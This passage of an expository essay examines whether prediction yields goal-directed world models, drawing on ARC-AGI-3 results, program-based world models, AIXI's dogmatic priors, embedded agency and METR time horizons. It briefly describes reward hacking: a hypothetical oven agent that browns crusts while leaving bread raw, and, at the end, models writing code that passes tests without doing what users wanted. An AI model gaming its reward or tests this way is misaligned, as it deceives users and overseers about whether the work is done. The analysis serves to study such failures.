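In the full list, the two models far ahead of the rest are also the only two whose training data extends past the benchmark's release, so they may have seen the public games or discussions of them. The semi-private games use largely different mechanics, so this wouldn't have given the models the answers, but it could have taught them what kind of game to expect. They are also among the newest models and may simply be better, so the dates alone are not enough to establish that exposure helped.

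### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same semi-private games, using the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations so that they still fit in the context.

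With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% at that setting, 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum. Most of the shortfall in the Standard harness seems to come from the model losing history between turns, since it can evidently work out the games when it keeps more of that history. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper than the best Standard run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. It still cost about $340 per game, whereas the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

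The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can learn when its memory works as intended. In March, ARC Prize planned to keep harnesses out of its official scores, but it now reports both Standard and adapter scores. OpenAI had already reported, in a July post cited by the text-game benchmark *DiG-bench* (2026), that enabling two settings tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores.

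Astra also needed little experience. The human baseline is the median player on a first attempt. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games the systems could solve. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a statement that OpenAI published, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity". ARC Prize cautions that its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the world.

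### World models written as programs

Astra's notes looked rather like code. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to describe an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a different harness, where it could run programs, it wrote a solver for a maze with moving guards and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. Other researchers have built systems around programs that model the environment. A language model writes one or a few of these programs, and the system plans by running them, whereas AIXI averages over every program that could be its environment.

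An early example is WorldCoder, by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis (2024). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model writes Python functions that give the next state and the reward for each action. The agent can then plan without calling the language model again. WorldCoder judges a program by whether it agrees with past experience and by an optimistic criterion, which favours programs in which some plan leads to reward. The goal therefore affects which model the agent tries. An overoptimistic program is also useful, because following its plan produces an observation that shows the program is wrong.

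WorldCoder searches for a single program that describes the whole environment, and *PoE-World* (2025) reports that this approach works poorly beyond simple grid worlds. PoE-World instead uses many small programs and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the agent presses right when there is a wall to the player's right. One program, "pressing right moves the player right", gives moving a probability of 0.9 and standing still 0.1. Another, "walls stop the player", gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The products are 0.009 for moving and 0.099 for standing still, so after rescaling, the player stands still with probability 0.92. An equally weighted mixture of the two programs would give only 0.55.

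Multiplying the programs' predictions lets each program cover one part of the environment, because a program that gives every outcome the same probability doesn't change the combined prediction. In a mixture, each program has to predict the whole environment and loses weight for whatever it gets wrong. Because its programs output probabilities, PoE-World can also model random events. From a brief demonstration, it built models good enough for planning in Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge, which has far more objects and rules than a simple grid world.

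The problem is simpler in board games, where someone can supply the rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), in which Lehrach and colleagues had a language model turn written rules and sample games into a Python simulator. A tree search using the simulator played better than the language model did when it chose moves directly.

Lehrach and colleagues accepted a simulator if it correctly predicted the results of randomly chosen moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces their main finding on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four but shows that this check doesn't guarantee a simulator good enough to play with. For example, if a rule matters in one random position in a thousand, a program that omits it still predicts 99.9% of random moves correctly. But if the omission makes a losing line of play look like a win,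 the tree search will choose that line whenever it can. Li and Teng's warning about rare data is therefore more serious for an agent that plans, because planning can repeatedly lead it into positions that are rare in random play.

### One program through its loop

Zeng and colleagues give the fullest account of how a system can learn such a program while playing a game whose rules and goal are both unknown. Their harness, Schema, gives a language model a place to keep its program and tools for testing it, while the language model decides which tools to use and when. The third level of LS20 shows how the parts work together.

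1. **Write.** The language model writes a program that takes the current frame, a record of anything hidden from view, and an action, and returns a prediction of the next frame.
2. **Act and compare.** The harness plays the chosen actions one at a time and compares each result with the prediction. In LS20, the program predicted that the carried symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness cancelled the rest of the plan and reported the mismatch.
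3. **Revise and replay.** Replaying the game so far showed that the program had predicted 138 of 139 actions correctly. After the language model had added a rule for the marker that changes colour, it predicted all 139.
4. **Plan.** A search inside the program examined 795 distinct states and found a way to finish the level in 15 actions. This used up no actions in the real game.

The language model can also give the search a different target, such as a situation where two possible rules would lead to different results. The same program can then be used to design experiments as well as to win.

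A game from *DiG-bench* shows how few observations this can take. Some strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule, and the player may ask about any string before taking a quiz. With GPT-6 Astra as the language model, Schema asked about twelve strings. The string "a" satisfied the rule but "ba" did not, which ruled out "ends in a". Then "ac" satisfied it, which ruled out "starts and ends in a". The next candidate, "more a's than b's", fit the three remaining tests, "baa", "abba" and "cad". Schema got all eight quiz questions right.

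However, the twelve answers don't determine the rule, because they and the eight quiz answers also fit "more a's than b's, and at least as many a's as c's". A learner can reject this longer rule only by preferring shorter rules, or the kind of rule that people put in games.

### What the loop adds

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, using Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These models scored between 45.4% and 62.3% with the ordinary coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI supply, and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema. In the best run, Claude Fable 5 finished all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, or 57% of the human total. It averaged about 54 actions per level, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent that used context trees, needed 5,000 cycles to learn a maze of four cells. But Schema's language models had already learned a great deal about games and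 programming in training, while MC-AIXI-CTW started without any prior knowledge.

These scores aren't comparable to Astra's 99.9%, because the public games are easier and harness designers can study them. ARC Prize doesn't accept the scores as evidence of progress. In its own tests, a harness developed at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

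Comparisons within the same set of games are more informative. Zeng and colleagues removed one part of Schema at a time and tested each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten of the longest games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in English instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No comparison with predictions while acting | 52.4% |

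Every part seems to help, but the differences are uncertain. In the main evaluation, the complete system averaged about 85% on the same ten games with the same language model, so its score varied more between evaluations than it fell when the replay was removed.

The failures show what each part does. On the second level of LS20, the version without comparisons planned 43 actions on the assumption that energy stations were reusable. The station disappeared on the first action, which contradicted the assumption, but the system continued with the remaining 42 and ran out of energy. On the fifth level, the version without search had a program that passed all 252 checks against past play. It still needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system, because the language model had to work out the route and its timing itself.

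In another game, the version without replay changed its program to fix a mistake on the third level. The new program then got only one of the first level's 16 recorded actions right, whereas the old one had got all 16. With Claude Opus 4.8, even the complete system didn't finish every game. It completed only five of the ten levels in one game and four of six in another.

The program also compresses experience. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Schema's program had 2,012 lines after about 20,000 actions, while a version that kept notes in English had written 6,133 lines. Schema inferred from one move across ice that the player slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends, and nine further moves confirmed the rule. Almost 25,000 actions later, it used the same code to plan a 38-action route through a new room, and every prediction was correct. In its single run, Schema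 collected 33 of the 100 gems. The 50 best human players on the leaderboard collected a median of 29, and the best of them collected 80.

### Exploring before the question is known

A high score in a game shows that the player learned enough to win, but it may have learned nothing else. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader test called WorldTest. The player first explores an environment without rewards or a time limit, then faces a task in a modified version of it. The player knows the type of task before exploring but learns the details only afterwards.

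AutumnBench applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and imitations of physical processes such as plant growth. Each world comes with three tasks:

- **Filling in a hidden part.** The player watches a sequence of frames with some areas covered, then picks the right contents for the last frame from six options.
- **Detecting a change.** One rule of the world changes during play, and the player must say when. Late answers earn partial credit and premature ones earn nothing.
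- **Planning.** The player must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement and can no longer reset the world.

A player who had learned only how to reach one goal would do badly on at least some of these tasks. Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025 (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3). People scored close to the maximum and outscored every model on all three types of task.

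The way Warrier and colleagues calculated the human score exaggerates this gap. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, chosen because many participants made little effort. On a task marked simply right or wrong, the human score is 1 even if only five of the twenty succeeded. Each model had one attempt, so a model with the same one-in-four chance of success would average 0.25. The planning scores also need to be compared with chance, because an agent that acts at random reaches the goal within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time on average, and always does so in nine of the 43 worlds.

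The records of exploration are more revealing than the scores. People used about an eighth of their distinct actions to reset the world and another eighth to do nothing, while no model reached 7% for the two combined. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Both actions are useful experiments, because doing nothing shows what changes by itself and a reset lets the player repeat a sequence of actions with one of them altered. People seem to have used resets this way, since their actions before and after a reset were much more alike than the models' were. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between resetting and better scores, and haven't shown that one caused the other.

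More expensive models did not reliably do better. Scores rose steadily with cost per problem in 25 worlds but not in the other 18. This is weak evidence about the effect of computation, because it compares five different models, not different budgets for the same model.

The models also failed to revise what they had learned. In the task with hidden areas, some identified a contradiction between the frames and a rule they had inferred while exploring, but still answered according to the rule. Schema's replay guards against this because a program that contradicts a recorded frame fails the check, however plausible its rules are. Replay can't make up for poor exploration. If the recordings never show the world left alone, a program can pass every check and still be wrong about what happens then.

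## Why prediction alone is not goal-directed modelling

Players in AutumnBench choose what to try next, whereas Solomonoff induction has no control over the data it receives. There are several objections to the idea that sufficiently good prediction would supply everything else, and some of them matter much more when computation is limited. The argument for the idea is that someone who could predict the consequences of every action would only have to pick the best one.

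### Ten bits of wallpaper and one bit of door

Suppose a camera films a room with two doors and patterned wallpaper under shifting light. In every frame one of the doors opens, and a player standing in front of it earns a point. The light and the doors both follow rules, but a small model can learn only one of the rules. Learning the rule for the light reduces log loss by 10 bits per frame. Learning the rule for the doors reduces it by only one bit, because it replaces a 50/50 guess with certainty.

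| What the model learns | Avoidable log loss per frame | Points per frame |
|---|---|---|
| The wallpaper | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| The doors | 10 bits | 1 |

The wallpaper model's log loss is lower by 9 bits per frame, so after 100 frames Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds in its favour by 2^900, and more data raises them further. Yet a player who uses this model earns no more than by guessing. Weighting the door's bit more than ten times as heavily as the other bits would reverse the ranking, but that weight has to come from the reward, since nothing else in the film supplies it.

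The usual reply is that Solomonoff induction also predicts every computable function of its data, including which door opened. This is correct for the ideal predictor, because a predictor's expected excess loss on a function of the data is never greater than its expected excess loss on the data. If the whole film has a 1,000-bit description, the ideal predictor's excess loss is at most about 1,000 bits in total, including its excess loss on the doors. Guessing the door adds one bit of excess loss per frame, so the ideal predictor can't keep guessing for much more than 1,000 frames.

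The same inequality holds for the small wallpaper model but is almost useless there. That model's excess loss is one bit per frame, so its excess loss on the doors is at most that much, which is the same as for a model that has learned nothing about the doors. The guarantee is informative only for models that have already learned nearly everything in the film.

Someone could instead use a filter to reduce each frame of the film to one digit for the door that opened. Even a very small model could then learn the rule. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* gives a reason to expect that rough summaries often follow simple rules of their own. In its example, a simple cellular automaton (a row of cells that change by a fixed rule) predicts whether regions of a more complicated one will have the same density of black cells. But we can't choose a summary by how predictable it is, because a filter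 that always prints zero would be the easiest to predict.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, has a criterion that takes the goal into account. It is called the value equivalence principle. To plan, an agent needs the quantity

r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) v(s'),

which is the reward r for taking action a in state s, plus the average value v of the states that may follow, reduced by a discount factor γ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if averaging this quantity over each policy's actions gives the same result in the model as in the environment. If the values depend only on the doors, the door model passes this test and the wallpaper model fails it. Adding policies and value functions to the set rules out more models, until only the true environment is left.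 *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) puts the idea less formally, saying that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

A model with such a narrow purpose can become useless when circumstances change. Suppose the owner of the room stops following the old rule and starts marking the wallpaper to show which door will open next. A model that ignores the wallpaper cannot learn the new rule. So an agent that expects its goals or surroundings to change has a reason to model more than its current goal requires. How much more depends on the changes it expects.

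### Actions not taken

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, calls passivity the main theoretical limitation of Solomonoff induction. He gives the examples of predicting how the planets move and predicting a stock market as an investor too small to affect prices. In both cases, the prediction has no effect on what happens next.

A passive predictor can also leave important questions permanently unresolved. Suppose a log shows that a lamp and a fan always come on together. Either the lamp's switch also powers the fan, or a timer controls both. Both hypotheses give every entry the same probability, so a log of any length leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. Solomonoff's theorem still holds, since it covers only predictions of the log. But someone who wants the fan on needs to know which hypothesis is right, and could find out by pressing the switch.

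AIXI, which picks the actions that the universal mixture predicts will earn the most reward, can press the switch, but whether it does depends on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that can keep AIXI from ever trying anything new.

The dogmatic prior combines the ordinary universal mixture with one extra hypothesis. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the mixture while the agent follows some fixed policy, but predicts zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and give the extra hypothesis ten times the weight of the mixture. Suppose the policy is to stay in a room with a reward of 0.3 per step, while the room next door has a reward of 0.9. The agent assigns a probability of 10/11 to getting no reward after it moves, so it values moving at no more than 1/11,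 or about 0.09. This is less than 0.3, so it stays. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about the first room, so nothing the agent sees there changes their weights, and it never discovers that the other room is better.

AIXI's predictions of what it actually sees are sound. But as Leike and Hutter explain, it learns the value of the actions it takes, and generally not the value of those it doesn't take. In one of their examples, AIXI earns a point for each digit it guesses correctly. It keeps to a fixed policy that gets only every third digit right, even though tossing a coin would do better.

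For prediction, changing the reference machine adds at most a constant number of bits to the total loss. In the example with two rooms, four extra bits are enough to make the dogmatic machine behave like the ordinary one, yet the agent loses reward forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that no equivalent of the invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. The same problem affects a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. With a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

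Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a machine is an unnatural choice, but requiring short translations to and from some trusted machine would still leave the trusted machine to be chosen. Limiting the agent's computation doesn't remove the danger either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action.

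A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that does this. The value it achieves, averaged over time, approaches the best available, whatever the reference machine. However, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. The standard it meets is also weak, because the best available value depends on the situation the agent has reached. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard, since no action there could improve its value.

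The agent needs no extra exploration if it considers only simple environments where it can always recover from a mistake, and if it looks further and further ahead. Assuming that it can always recover is a strong assumption, which may not hold if the agent could break something valuable.

### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Predictions can affect the future if somebody acts on them. Suppose that when a forecaster publicly predicts that a share p of drivers will take a bridge, a share 1 − p actually take it. A forecast of 80% leads to 20%, and only a forecast of 50% comes true. To find that number, the forecaster must include the forecast's effect in the traffic model.

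AIXI's hypotheses cannot include a world that contains AIXI, because they are all worlds that programs can generate, and no program can compute what AIXI does. Its predictions are guaranteed to converge only if the true world has a positive weight, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. A computable predictor can also lose this guarantee if its world contains a rival that runs a copy of it and always does the opposite of what it predicts. The rival's actions then form Putnam's diagonal sequence.

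Demski and Garrabrant's argument from embedded agency (2019) is that every real agent is part of the world it models. Other agents in that world may be forming beliefs about the agent, which it has to take into account. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) accept the argument and try to repair the theory. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent.

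The list of hypotheses must then include universes containing agents that use this same list. Meulemans and colleagues build on the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that earlier researchers designed for this kind of circularity. A program can query it about whether some program's probability of printing a 1 is greater than a given number, even if that program also uses the oracle. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random, and the program prints each digit half the time. This resembles the 50% forecast for the bridge.

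Meulemans and colleagues adapt this oracle to their agents and prove that a second kind exists, which answers questions about the universal mixture itself. With either oracle, a universe that contains the agents has positive weight, so their predictions converge. But neither oracle is computable. The older one also allows the probability of programs that never finish to be distributed arbitrarily. The new one avoids that defect, but all its users must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

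An agent that predicts itself may also act differently. Suppose two copies of one agent must each cooperate or defect without communicating. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed scores more by defecting, whatever that choice is. If it instead treats its own choice as evidence of its twin's, it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues defend this second way of reasoning, called evidential decision theory, which is controversial because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

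A prior that favours short programs gives agents reason to expect such similarities between programs. If two agents each have a 1,000-bit program, describing both takes roughly 1,000 bits in a universe where they share one program, but 2,000 bits in a universe where their programs have nothing in common.

The new theory doesn't solve the problem of dogmatic priors and may make it worse. An agent can now treat leaving a routine as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards, and so never leave the routine.

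This objection probably matters less for practical predictors than the other objections do, because practical predictors lack the universal guarantee anyway and a rough model of oneself can be useful. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a transformer trained on records of agents predicting one another can answer without working through an endless chain of "I predict that you predict". They say it is an open problem whether training can make such a network approximate Bayesian prediction reliably in a changing world.

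### Predicting success and pursuing it

Suppose 1,000 people have tried to cross a marsh. Of these, 900 took the old path and 450 of them succeeded, while 100 took a new path and 90 of them succeeded. A predictor trained on these records should give a probability of 450/540, or 83%, that a successful walker took the old path. But someone who wants to get across should take the new one.

The predictor could also give the success rate for each path, which is the information needed for this decision. But someone has to ask for these rates, compare them, and prefer getting across to getting stuck. Even then, the rates may mislead if the fittest walkers chose the new path, and only an experiment could rule that out.

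AIXI has a preference because it receives a numerical reward, but the reward may not match what its designer wanted. Suppose an agent controlling an oven earns a point whenever its camera detects a loaf with a brown crust. High heat browns the crust quickly but leaves the middle raw. An agent with a perfect model of baking would foresee this and still choose high heat if that earned more points per hour. Better prediction can make this kind of failure more likely, because it helps the agent find the shortcut.

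A predictor may also need to work out what others are trying to achieve. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats this as a choice between describing a system as a device, by its output for each input, and describing it as an agent, by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is a device or an agent from its behaviour alone. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations based on mechanisms, which people usually prefer for planets, from those based on beliefs and goals, which they usually prefer for animals.

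Orseau and colleagues illustrate their method with an object that moves on a small grid. In a similar case, suppose an object repeatedly makes eight moves and arrives at food that was five cells away along one axis and three along the other. If we describe the object as a device that picks each of the four directions at random, every path takes 16 bits. Suppose we instead describe it as an agent that takes a shortest route to the food, and that this description takes 20 bits to state. There are 56 shortest routes, so each path adds 5.8 bits. After one path, the device description is shorter, at 16 bits against 25.8. After three paths, with the food in a different place each time, the totals are 48 bits for the device and 37.4 for the agent, which makes the agent about 1,500 times as probable.

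The universal mixture already includes descriptions of goal-directed behaviour, because a program can contain a planner. A limited predictor may have to learn to model this behaviour as a separate skill. Even then, it has no goal of its own, since predicting that an animal will look for food doesn't involve wanting the food.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In principle, then, a limited predictor may leave out much of the world it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how much a real network leaves out. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun to predict the planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

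Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on examples of the forces acting on the planets. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. A network that already relied on this law should have needed few examples, but this network predicted the forces poorly. To find the rule it was following, the researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions in five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and three of the five did not contain the distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. The same method recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

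The comparison may be somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. So the positions may contain little information about the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. This doesn't explain why the formulas left out the distance, which the positions do reveal.

The board game Othello avoids this difficulty because the list of moves determines the board. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move, and the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. They then trained a network to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. A predictor that only has to output a legal next move doesn't need to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves, although the differences may matter later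 in the game.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on small, invented tasks that depended only on the board, and measured how they generalised using two scores with a maximum of 1. The first measures whether a network gives the same answer for the same board when different moves led to it, and the second measures whether it gives different answers for different boards. Training on Othello games left the transformer's first score at about 0.70 but lowered its second from 0.84 to 0.62. Networks with higher scores also did better on practical questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

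This resembles the wallpaper example, except that here the goal is to predict the next move. Training preserved much of what that goal required and neglected other features of the board. The orbits should be less of a problem for Solomonoff induction itself. A short program that outputs the orbits of 10 million solar systems would presumably contain the law of gravity, so describing the forces would take few extra bits. The results are therefore mainly evidence against the claim that training a network to predict brings it close to Solomonoff induction. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

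### What a capable agent must have learned

Training on goals can lead to a fuller model if the goals are varied enough. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can reach every state from every other. A goal is a series of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such series. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

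Someone who can observe which actions such an agent takes for different goals can then calculate the probability P of each transition to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The calculation resembles inferring beliefs from bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. We give the agent a goal it can achieve by having the door open either at most k times or more than k times in 20 pulls, and its first action commits it to one of these. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 14, it behaves as if the probability were about 0.7.

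For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 if the agent can handle a series of 51 sub-goals, and about 0.01 if it can handle 5,001. The relative error can be large for rare transitions, so the agent may know little about them. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

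The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

The theorem is compatible with the value equivalence principle because the two apply to different ranges of goals. The principle allows a model to leave out the wallpaper if the agent only ever has to choose a door. Richens and colleagues' agent must be able to pursue goals involving any state, so it has to model the patterns on the wallpaper if they are part of the state.

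The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses a model to plan, since it shows only that someone else could reconstruct one from the agent's choices. The reconstructed model may not identify causes. If two features of the environment change together, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which affects the other, although it may need to know once the environment itself changes. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result for agents that see only part of it.

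So an agent that is good at a wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The theorem does not imply that a good predictor will be good at achieving goals.

### Prediction followed by reinforcement

Most current AI agents combine prediction with training on goals. Developers first train a network to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. Meulemans and colleagues credit this combination with significant gains in mathematics and programming. They add that the second stage typically uses the predictor only as a starting point for choosing actions and does not use its predictions to look ahead.

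METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models' time horizons on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

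A task of that length requires much more than plausibly continuing a text. A programmer has to find the relevant parts of a large program, run tests, and notice when an earlier change has caused a new fault. Systems that began as predictors can evidently learn to do these things to a considerable degree. The objections about relevance and action therefore apply to prediction alone, and do not show that prediction is a poor foundation for an agent.

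METR's figures don't show how much each ingredient contributes, because GPT-4 had also received reinforcement training, and later models differ from it in size, training data and tools too. Software also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can test the result. In most such tasks, a person has already stated the goal. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that some systems can also discover an unstated goal, but the games' designers had chosen one for them to find. People who write both the task and the tests can still make the oven designer's mistake, so even a model with a longer time horizon can write a program that passes its tests without doing what the user wanted.
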